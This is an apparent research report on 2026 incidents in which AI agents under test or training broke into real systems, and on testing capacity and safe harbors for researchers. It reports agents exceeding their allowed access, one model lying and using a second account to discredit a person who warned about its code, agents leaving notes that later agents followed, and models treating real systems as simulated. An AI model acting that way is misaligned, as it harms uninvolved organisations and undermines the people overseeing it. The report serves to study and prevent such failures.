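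Other customers of Irregular had similar cases. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional name. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, and Google says the model withdrew each time it identified the company as real. Willison (2026) quotes news reports on the Meta and Google cases. None of the three developers gave a number of runs.

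These cases may involve fewer victims than the separate announcements suggest. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that models from a few of its customers targeted the same real domain, so adding up the companies' figures could count its owner several times. Models from more than one AI developer broke into that owner's systems, though the owner had no connection to any of the developers.

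### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. It ran seven models on them in 122 attempts and gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet between July 25 and July 28.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir warned its maintainer about the code. Mythos 5 then used a second account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the code.

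AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. The maintainers and Demir still had to deal with an agent that kept lying and turned out to be part of a government test, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help remove what the agent left behind. AISI concedes that in several cases only the vigilance of people outside the test prevented a worse outcome.

### From 19 actions to a rate

The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, so about 8% of runs had at least one. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models.

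The 10 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public. Without the agent that left the messages, the count might have been considerably lower.

In Anthropic's original figures, the rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was more than 1,900 times higher, but the gap doesn't measure how careful each organization was, because the tests differed. AISI gave a small number of very capable models a hard hacking task and an open connection, while Anthropic's total covers a much larger and more varied collection of tests.

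Anthropic and AISI also counted different things. Anthropic counted cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems, while AISI included failed attempts and registering accounts with outside services. AISI's total might be close to zero under Anthropic's definition, since its agents' most serious attempts failed, and Anthropic's total would probably be higher under AISI's. AISI was also able to have experts review 122 transcripts, while Anthropic relied on an AI search that missed some cases.

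Irregular says that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. That rate counts simulations, while the figure of 700 out of 1,200 for the Hugging Face attack counts agents. The Hugging Face figure would be a poor estimate of how often tests go wrong, because it includes only agents that had already joined the message board.

### Testing or training?

An evaluation measures what a model can do, while a training run changes the model, in reinforcement learning by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Companies train models mainly to make them more useful, so the harm from a training accident is a result of building AI and would occur even if nobody tested for safety.

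In OpenAI's training runs in May, agents began using the internal software service as a message board to leave each other notes. They also found ways onto the internet and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials. One experiment created a repository and a small application on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed. That intrusion happened during evaluations, but the model behind it had been in training while the message board existed.

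Willison suspects that training explains the incident, because developers add safety behavior late in the process. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the Claude models in Anthropic's cases had been through safety training.

The attack on RubyGems, the main public source of software for the Ruby programming language, looks more like the result of training than of testing. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that RubyGems had stopped accepting new accounts during a "major malicious attack" from an unknown source. Four months later, three researchers linked the attack to OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that it involved about 2,000 packages and that OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign.

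The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is strong but circumstantial. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, explains that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details and that the agents' methods resembled those of agents OpenAI had already acknowledged. Many packages collected public documents from UK government websites, which sounds like practice in web research. The agents also tried to steal keys that control RubyGems accounts, perhaps without success. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) describes the agents as "being tested", so it isn't certain whether this was practice or a test. The effect on a programmer who wanted to publish a first Ruby package that week was the same either way.

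Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also found activity by OpenAI's agents, starting around the same time. The agents edited practice pages, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts. Willison's account mentions heavy traffic but no outage or slowdown. The effect on other users would depend on timing. For example, 500,000 queries spread evenly over a month would be about one every five seconds, which is trivial, but the same number in an hour would be about 139 a second, which other users might well notice. Willison's best guess is that these agents were being trained for research tasks.

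Two further cases came up in October. Australia's parliament was examining a breach involving Medicare, and OpenAI said it had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, and that nobody processed them. The first case seems to have happened during training, while the second could have happened during training or testing.

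### Why the agents reached real systems

The testers had lost control of internet access in different ways. OpenAI had blocked it, but the agents broke through. AISI had allowed it on purpose. At Irregular, it was open by mistake. That mistake is the easiest of the three problems to prevent, because someone can check before a test whether the machine can load an outside web page.

Irregular's fictional company name made that mistake worse. Its staff had checked for real companies with the same name but missed the domain because it was obscure. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. That can't explain everything, because Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved a matching name. All three had the open connection.

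Unclear instructions also contributed. Anthropic didn't tell the models in its prompts which systems they could attack. AISI named the simulated networks in its instructions and put several systems off limits, but didn't tell the agents what they could use the internet for.

Better instructions would probably have helped, though not reliably. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

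Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, but has since decided that this explanation was too generous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly recognized such evidence in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found that even strong hints didn't change the model's behavior, but an unambiguous statement that a system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route.

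Tasks that were impossible, or seemed so, were another common factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Some of AISI's runs had faulty instructions that made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Anthropic's research model looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down automatically. When Anthropic replayed that run and gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. Providing such a command is a simple precaution, at least for that model.

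Finally, OpenAI didn't monitor the tests closely enough. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. The agents then overloaded the internal software service until it failed on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7, four days before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had similar monitors at the time but didn't run them on these tests.

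AISI noticed its incident through general security monitoring on the last of the four days, then stopped everything within about an hour. Irregular points out that a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software raises an alarm over almost everything the model does. But a connection to a machine outside the test network is a much clearer signal than the content of an attack, and testers can look for it separately.

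### How long people waited to be told

| Case | When it happened | When those affected learned the source | When the public did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 10–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| First three incidents (Anthropic) | From April | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Fourth incident (Anthropic) | January | August or September | September |
| Cyber ranges (AISI) | July 25–28 | By August 4 | August 4 |
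| Irregular test (OpenAI) | Date not given | By August 4 | August 4 |
| Irregular test (Meta) | Date not given | Date not given | August 5 |
| Irregular test (Google) | May | Date not given | September 18 |
| RubyGems (OpenAI, probably training) | May | September, reportedly | September |

Most of the delay in disclosing the incidents came before the testers knew what had happened. Anthropic started telling the companies three days after it identified its first three incidents, and told the public after six. The first two companies it notified hadn't noticed anything, so for up to three months they had no reason to change the credentials that Claude had taken.

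Hugging Face noticed the attack and spent days investigating an attacker whose actions were recorded in OpenAI's logs. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies made the connection. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected it. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them.

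Google knew about its cases in July but chose to say nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, at least seven weeks later. Google argued that its model had caused no harm and had left as soon as it recognized a real company. Although this is a reason to consider the cases less serious, it is a poor reason not to publish them. If each company reports only the intrusions it considers harmful, outsiders can't tell how often these tests go wrong.

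Late discovery also allowed more incidents. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by Irregular, and in each test a mistake had left internet access open. If either company had read the January transcript that month, it could have closed the connection before April.

### Who was responsible?

Meta blamed Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four separate failures by models. That view seems incomplete, because Anthropic's later findings suggest that a better-behaved model would have stopped sooner.

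Irregular accepts that it chose the name and failed to notice that it matched a real site's name. It also says that the real site lacked common security practices, so most leading models could easily have broken into it. Weak security explains why the attacks succeeded, but it doesn't make the owner responsible. Many small organizations have weak passwords, and this one never agreed to a test.

The AI developers probably deserve more of the blame than Irregular, their contractor. Irregular built the environment and should have checked it, but the developers chose Irregular and supplied powerful models without their usual filters. Anthropic also had transcripts that showed the break-ins and didn't review them properly for months. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can't have left much time for checking.

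AISI acknowledges that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled filters. AISI also argues that it exists to uncover such behavior. The finding is valuable and may protect many people from similar agents later, but AISI could have learned much the same thing by building a simulated GitHub with simulated programmers.

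OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred". Modal said its customer had left a program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was never compromised. Hugging Face has since added a note to its security page telling AI agents that a related benchmark is available on GitHub and that they don't need to hack the site to get it.

The independent investigation leaves some questions about OpenAI's conduct unanswered. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period excludes the May training runs and most of the missed warnings.

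### What changed afterward

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and locked away the research model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the company now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever it is trained or tested with access to tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might have stopped the ExploitGym run that set off the June 27 alert.

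Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day its review began. Contractors must now meet security requirements before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has also built monitors that can block an action during a test, and says they reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents. A second kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the PyPI case because it also accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated.

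Newer models behave better, but not well enough for testers to rely on them. In a simulated version of the PyPI task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual reviews and plans to check fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It warns that some tests still need controlled internet access, because real attackers can use the internet and testing without it could underestimate the danger.

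The companies and AISI made most of these changes separately. Irregular promised a white paper, with OpenAI's participation, on containing such tests. OpenAI said it would bring together government institutes, independent evaluators and other AI developers to improve shared practices, and would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. These were plans for common guidance and did not set a standard that testers had to meet.

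The affected organizations were notified and got some help with repairs. Anthropic said it was working with two of the companies to fix the damage, and AISI helped GitHub clean up. Neither OpenAI's August 26 account of the Hugging Face incident nor Anthropic's July announcement mentions compensation.

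## Can testing be given its own capacity?

Testing can be given its own capacity, and for many tests that capacity costs half as much as the ordinary service. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell delayed processing that doesn't count against a customer's normal rate limits. Using it probably doesn't protect the tester's account from abuse flags, though, and a test run outside the ordinary service can miss what users get. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral don't appear to sell a tier specifically for independent safety testing.

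### From a slower queue to a private machine

The table lists the options from least to most separate.

| Arrangement | What it separates | What stays shared | Who can get it | Price or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Timing and rate limits | Account, budget, filters | Any API customer | Half price, up to 24 hours |
| Low-priority service | Place in the queue | Account, filters and, at Google, rate limits | API customers, for some models | Half price at OpenAI; requests may fail |
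| Reserved throughput | Capacity at busy times | Account, filters | Enterprise customers at OpenAI | Dollars per minute, through sales staff |
| Private endpoint | The running copy of the model | Provider's rules, usually filters | Large customers | $70,200 a month per GPT-5 copy on an old price list |
| Pre-release access | The model, which has no customers yet | Provider's control of access | Testers the provider chooses | By agreement |
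| Open-weight model on own machines | Speed, limits, flags and filters | Nothing with a provider | Anyone with the hardware | Cost of the hardware |

Batch processing means submitting a file of requests and collecting the answers later. According to OpenAI's *Batch API*, a file can hold 50,000 requests, the answers arrive within 24 hours, and there is no limit on output tokens. The first use it lists is "running evaluations". According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can hold 100,000 requests. Most batches finish within an hour, but they can slow down when demand is high, and any requests unfinished after 24 hours expire.

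The separate limits would solve the travel agency's problem, because its developer could run a test on a busy afternoon without using the allowance the website needs. The test would still spend the organization's money, so it could exhaust a shared monthly budget. Neither company's batch documentation includes different rules on abuse, so harmful prompts in a batch can probably get the account flagged as easily as those sent individually.

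Batches suit tests with a fixed list of prompts but work poorly for an attacker who reads each answer before deciding what to try next, because every step could take an hour.

Low-priority service answers requests one at a time, but only when there is spare capacity. OpenAI's *Flex processing* costs the same as a batch, and OpenAI suggests using it for model evaluations. If capacity runs short, the request fails and the customer pays nothing. Google's *Flex inference* protects other users more, because Google may stop a low-priority request that is already running to make room for ordinary traffic. But Google counts these requests toward the customer's general rate limits, so testing could still stop the agency's chat assistant from working.

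Testers can also pay for faster service, which is probably the worst choice for other users. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises more consistent speed even at peak times, and Mistral's *Priority Tier* costs 1.75 times the standard price.

With reserved throughput, a customer pays in advance for a set amount of capacity. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* adds this capacity to the customer's normal rate limits and keeps it available at peak times. For models older than GPT-5.6, OpenAI's *Scale Tier* sells a fixed number of tokens per minute on one version of a model, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Service tiers* lists a similar product that is now available only to customers with an existing commitment and doesn't cover several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

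A private endpoint gives one customer its own running copy of a model. OpenAI's *Reserved Capacity*, a price list the company has since replaced, gave a price of $70,200 a month for each copy of GPT-5 on a three-month commitment, with a minimum of three copies. The smallest possible purchase was therefore $631,800.

Testing a model before it goes on sale can't slow down the model's customers, because it has none yet, but the test may use chips that other models need. Private companies, as well as governments, sometimes get this early access. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch and published the results on launch day.

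Finally, testers can run models with published weights on their own machines. Hugging Face did this when commercial filters blocked its investigation of the July attack. No provider can flag the account or slow the test down, but the tester has to supply the hardware and contain the agents, and several professional teams failed at containment in 2026. Claude and GPT-6 can't be tested this way because their weights are not public.

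### What one large test costs

The very large jailbreak test described earlier had 500,000 requests, with 250 million input tokens and about 1.63 billion output tokens. The table shows its cost on GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's September 2026 prices.

| Way of buying | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or low-priority | $5 / $25 | $42,088 |
| Standard | $10 / $50 | $84,175 |
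| Reserved, $2 a minute for 30 days | Standard prices count against the reservation | $86,400 |
| Fast | $20 / $100 | $168,350 |

The figure for reserved capacity assumes a 30-day minimum, as for OpenAI's older models, and the same price as standard usage. At $2 a minute, the test would run continuously for 29 days. A batch could do the same work much sooner at half the price, if the account's limit on queued prompts were high enough.

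Reserving capacity just for a test makes little sense unless the test has to run live. But a company that already reserves capacity for its website pays for it whether or not it is used, so a test that runs overnight and stays within the unused capacity costs nothing extra.

Most tests are much smaller. The earlier example of 40,000 requests with short answers would cost $640 on Claude Fable 5.2 at the standard rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*. That is more than the lowest tier's monthly spending cap of $500. Run as a batch, it would cost $320, leaving the tester's colleagues $180 for the rest of the month. Real evaluations can cost more per question because models reason at length. Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5 at about $2,200, the highest for any model it had tested.

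### Would the results still apply to real users?

The main objection to separate capacity is that tests run there may leave out parts of the service that users get along with the model, such as filters, routing rules and the provider's recent changes.

Automatic fallback doesn't work in Anthropic's batches, so the same question can get an answer from Claude Opus in an app but a refusal in a batch test.

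The difference is easy to overlook. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect, the institute's testing software, handles refusals. By default, a refused task usually scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed, but testers can tell Inspect to report an error instead. When the model runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting, so even ordinary customers may get different results depending on where they buy access.

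Routing can also distort repeated attempts. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. A tester who replays the same conversation ten times with fallback switched on might test Fable once and Opus nine times. These requests also count against Opus's rate limits, so a test of Fable can use up the customer's Opus allowance. If that allowance runs out, the customer gets a refusal.

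Updates are harder to deal with because they can make even a perfect test outdated, as Mercor found after the July filter change. Reserving one fixed version of a model might not have helped, since a provider can change the filters without changing the model.

A test can also change a model's behavior, even when it runs on the ordinary service. Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that Fable 5 recognized a software benchmark as a test in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. Models that recognized the benchmark often searched for an existing solution instead of working one out. Moving the test to different machines would not reduce this problem, but more realistic tasks might.

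### What happened to Fable 5's evaluators

Independent evaluators had great difficulty testing Fable 5 in June 2026 because its filters blocked some of their questions or sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators using the API got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback to another model.

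This happened much more often in some tests than in others. Most of the figures below come from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* and Artificial Analysis. The last row comes from the security company Endor Labs.

| Test | Subject | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuilding source code from compiled programs | 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
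| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions in many fields | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and made-up answers | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | About 8% |
| Endor Labs' test | Fixing security holes | 0% |

The filters blocked all 200 tasks in ProgramBench but none of the 200 in the Endor Labs test. A likely reason is that taking apart a compiled program looks more like an attack than repairing source code does. For its later model Opus 5, Anthropic similarly let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs.

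The figure for Agents' Last Exam is less certain. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, 17.6% on tasks involving Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple average across tasks, only about 15% of them involved Opus.

Evaluators had to decide whether to count Opus's answers. Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, published scores with and without them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Opus's answers counted, and 94th with 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus must therefore have answered more than a third of the questions correctly. Fable 5's score on the overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's questions triggered the filters. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA and two general knowledge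 tests as the ones mainly affected.

Both scores are useful. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often it will get a good answer, whichever model provides it. A researcher studying Fable 5 itself needs to leave Opus's answers out.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests because of Anthropic's rule on keeping traffic for 30 days. Running them would have meant handing over the foundation's private questions, which are valuable only while they stay secret.

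Separate capacity would not have solved any of this. The filters sent about 8% of Artificial Analysis's tasks to Opus even though it tested the model before any ordinary customer could use it. The problem continued in September, when older models helped with 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Counting those attempts as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, so about 16 of the 23 had succeeded.

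### Testing with the filters switched off

A provider can avoid these refusals by giving testers reduced-safeguard access, with some filters switched off. Testers then learn what the model can do, but not how well the public version protects people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* confirms that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers, so a hacking test on Mythos 5 can't show whether an ordinary Fable 5 user could get the same help.

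Testing a model without its filter can still be useful. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks without its filter, and the filter stops 98% of those successes, so users of the filtered product succeed 1.2% of the time. A second model has no filter but is bad at the tasks, so its users also succeed 1.2% of the time. The two products would look equally safe in a test. But if someone finds a way around the first model's filter, its success rate could jump to 60%, while the second model's would stay at 1.2%.

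Regulators and providers therefore need both measurements. The unfiltered test estimates how bad a failure of the safeguards could be, and the test on the ordinary product estimates how likely one is. A report that gives only one should at least make clear which.

An approved tester who chose OpenAI's specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, would also be paying more for a model that ordinary customers don't use. It costs $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

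### Mostly separate, with a check in production

For most tests with fixed prompts, the best compromise is to run nearly all the requests on separate capacity and confirm the result with a small sample on the ordinary service. In the 40,000-request example, the batch costs $320 and a live sample of 1,000 requests costs another $16. The sample uses three minutes of the lowest tier's output allowance for Fable 5.2, whereas running the whole test live would use two hours.

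A random sample of 1,000 attack requests can reveal large differences in success rate but not small ones. If 5% of the attacks succeed, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, and wider if many of the requests repeat the same prompt. The tester would notice a filter that cut the success rate from 5% to 1%, but not one that cut it to 4.5%. If no attacks succeed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which matters on a service with millions of users.

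The live sample could include some attacks that worked in the batch, to see whether the live filters stop them, and a random selection of those that failed, to find attacks that work only in production. It also makes sense to run a few dozen live requests before paying for the batch, in case the two services behave too differently for the batch to be worth the money. After a filter update, the tester can repeat just the sample.

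This design reduces the load on other users but may do little about abuse flags, because a classifier could rate a sample full of successful attacks as worse than the complete test. The design is also less useful for agents and for attacks that adapt to each answer, which may have to run entirely live. Low-priority service suits these better if delays and failed requests don't spoil the test.

### Who should pay?

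The present arrangement seems about right for batches and low-priority service. Testers pay half price for work that the provider can schedule around its busy hours, so they have a reason to accept slower answers.

It is harder to decide who should pay for more expensive forms of separation. Making testers buy reserved capacity would reduce testing, and there is probably too little already. The provider is better placed to pay, because separation protects its customers and it can spread the cost over all of them. But a provider that pays can also decide who tests, and may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it. Public money would reduce that problem, although the provider would still control access to its model.

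The current tiers favor rich or well-connected testers. OpenAI sells reserved capacity only to enterprise customers, and pre-release access requires an invitation. A graduate student can use batches and low-priority service, which Google suggests for academic experiments on a limited budget. Open-weight models are available to everyone in principle, but the largest ones need expensive machines.

Testers approved by a provider don't always hold back bad results. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic before the launch and still published an unflattering fallback rate. But it was ranking the model's abilities, not trying to break its safeguards, so this is little evidence of how a provider would treat a more hostile tester.

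Governments have received the most explicit promise of testing capacity. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it offered US government partners earlier access to models with important new national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic didn't say how large the allocation would be or whether the machines would be separate from those that serve customers. The offer doesn't cover universities or small nonprofits.

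A tier for independent safety testing would not need much new technology. Batches already have separate limits, and Anthropic could make automatic fallback work in them so that the results match what users get. Testers would also need a way to identify their work as a test. OpenAI already lets customers attach notes to a batch, but its documentation doesn't say that abuse monitoring uses them.

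## What do safe harbors promise, and whom do they protect?

Safe harbors mainly protect testers from the provider. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow stated rules. A technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts for testing, which also helps colleagues and customers who depend on those accounts. Neither protects unrelated users whose service a test slows down, and neither can authorize testers to enter another company's systems.

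### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues, whose 2024 paper reported some of the suspensions described earlier, want AI companies to offer both. Under the legal safe harbor they propose, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

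Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would review research proposals promptly, hear appeals and restore accounts it had wrongly penalized. It couldn't limit research just because the results might hurt its interests. These commitments don't require the company to switch off its filters.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. The duty that matters most to bystanders is to refrain from "disrupting systems" or "harming user experience". The paper doesn't specify how much a test can slow a service before it counts as harming user experience.

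Someone also has to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that decision for themselves, and Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change. If the company decides, it could declare that a researcher acted in bad faith because the result was embarrassing.

### Who would vouch for researchers?

The prompts alone don't show who is a researcher, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or government bodies vouch for people. Each organization would get its own keys to the model, decide which researchers could use them and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for access to Meta's user data.

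The paper also sketches a registration system. Before testing, researchers would fill in a form with their key, affiliation, topics and timeline. If monitoring later flagged the account, the company would look for the form and could suspend the account if there wasn't one. Otherwise, it would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, whether the flagged prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within perhaps 30 days.

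Registration could also help other users, because a provider that knows about a test in advance can move it to separate capacity or ask the tester to run it at night. The registration form should therefore also include the number of requests the tester expects to send, which the paper doesn't list. If the suspended account ran the travel agency's chat assistant, a thirty-day review of one developer's test could leave the agency without service for a month. The provider could avoid this by restoring the account for ordinary use during the appeal.

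### What companies offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None of the companies had a full legal safe harbor for safety research. Anthropic's and Meta's protections covered only traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if researchers immediately reported any answers that broke its rules. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process for suspended users.

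OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, though the exact scope was unclear. Almost a year after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer offering outside evaluators comprehensive protection. Anthropic has introduced appeals since the proposal, as its 2026 figures show.

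### Why researchers worry about US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the authorization allows, and companies can sue under it. A jailbreaker usually has a valid account, so it isn't obvious that the law applies, but a company could argue that the account didn't permit jailbreaking. OpenAI similarly alleged in its copyright dispute with The New York Times that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

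Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A login system might count as such a measure. This is a particular worry for suspended researchers such as Boucher, who would need a new account to keep testing.

A company's promise not to sue doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist answers, because racist answers aren't a security flaw in the usual sense. HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with security researchers, asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the existing language doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (Johnson,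 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Some tests could also be crimes regardless of the department's policy on hacking, because producing certain images is illegal in some places even for research.

New state AI laws haven't filled the gap. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states, including four bills that are already law. None makes researchers liable, but none gives them a safe harbor either. Disclose.io worries that developers' duty to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks will give them another reason to refuse ambiguous requests. Connecticut's law reduces that problem by defining a cyberattack as unauthorized access, which excludes authorized tests, but a provider can still treat such a test as misuse.

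### The refused copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one that would let them study harmful outputs from generative AI, including biased or sexually explicit content. Opponents called the proposal too broad and said the researchers hadn't shown which technical protections they needed to get around.

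The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It thought Section 1201 didn't apply to most of the planned research but that certain prompts might violate it. It also believed the academics who said the law was discouraging their work.

The Copyright Office recommended denying the request, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. According to the Federal Register (2024), the office found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the decision was not a judgment on the research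 itself. The Librarian urged Congress to consider the issue and renewed the existing exemption for good-faith security research.

This reasoning suggests that many researchers need a technical safe harbor more than a legal one, because protection from lawsuits is of little use to them if they can no longer log in.

### From an open letter to the EU's code

The 2024 proposal came with an open letter that gathered more than 350 signatures, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). The signatures show that many people wanted such protections, but they didn't commit any company to offering them.

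A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a follow-up paper with 34 authors. That paper kept the safe harbor and added a standard form for reporting flaws. Reporters use it to explain how to reproduce the flaw and, if the flaw is a bad answer, how often it appears. The paper also proposed a coordination center that would pass reports to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. Users of all those models could benefit from a single test. But they could also all get stricter filters at about the same time, so the center would need a good way to judge which flaws are worth fixing.

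HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into standard wording that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue good-faith researchers or report them, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also waives conflicting terms of service to a limited extent. The statement doesn't mention account suspensions. The waiver implies that a company shouldn't punish researchers for breaking those terms, but an automated system might still suspend their accounts.

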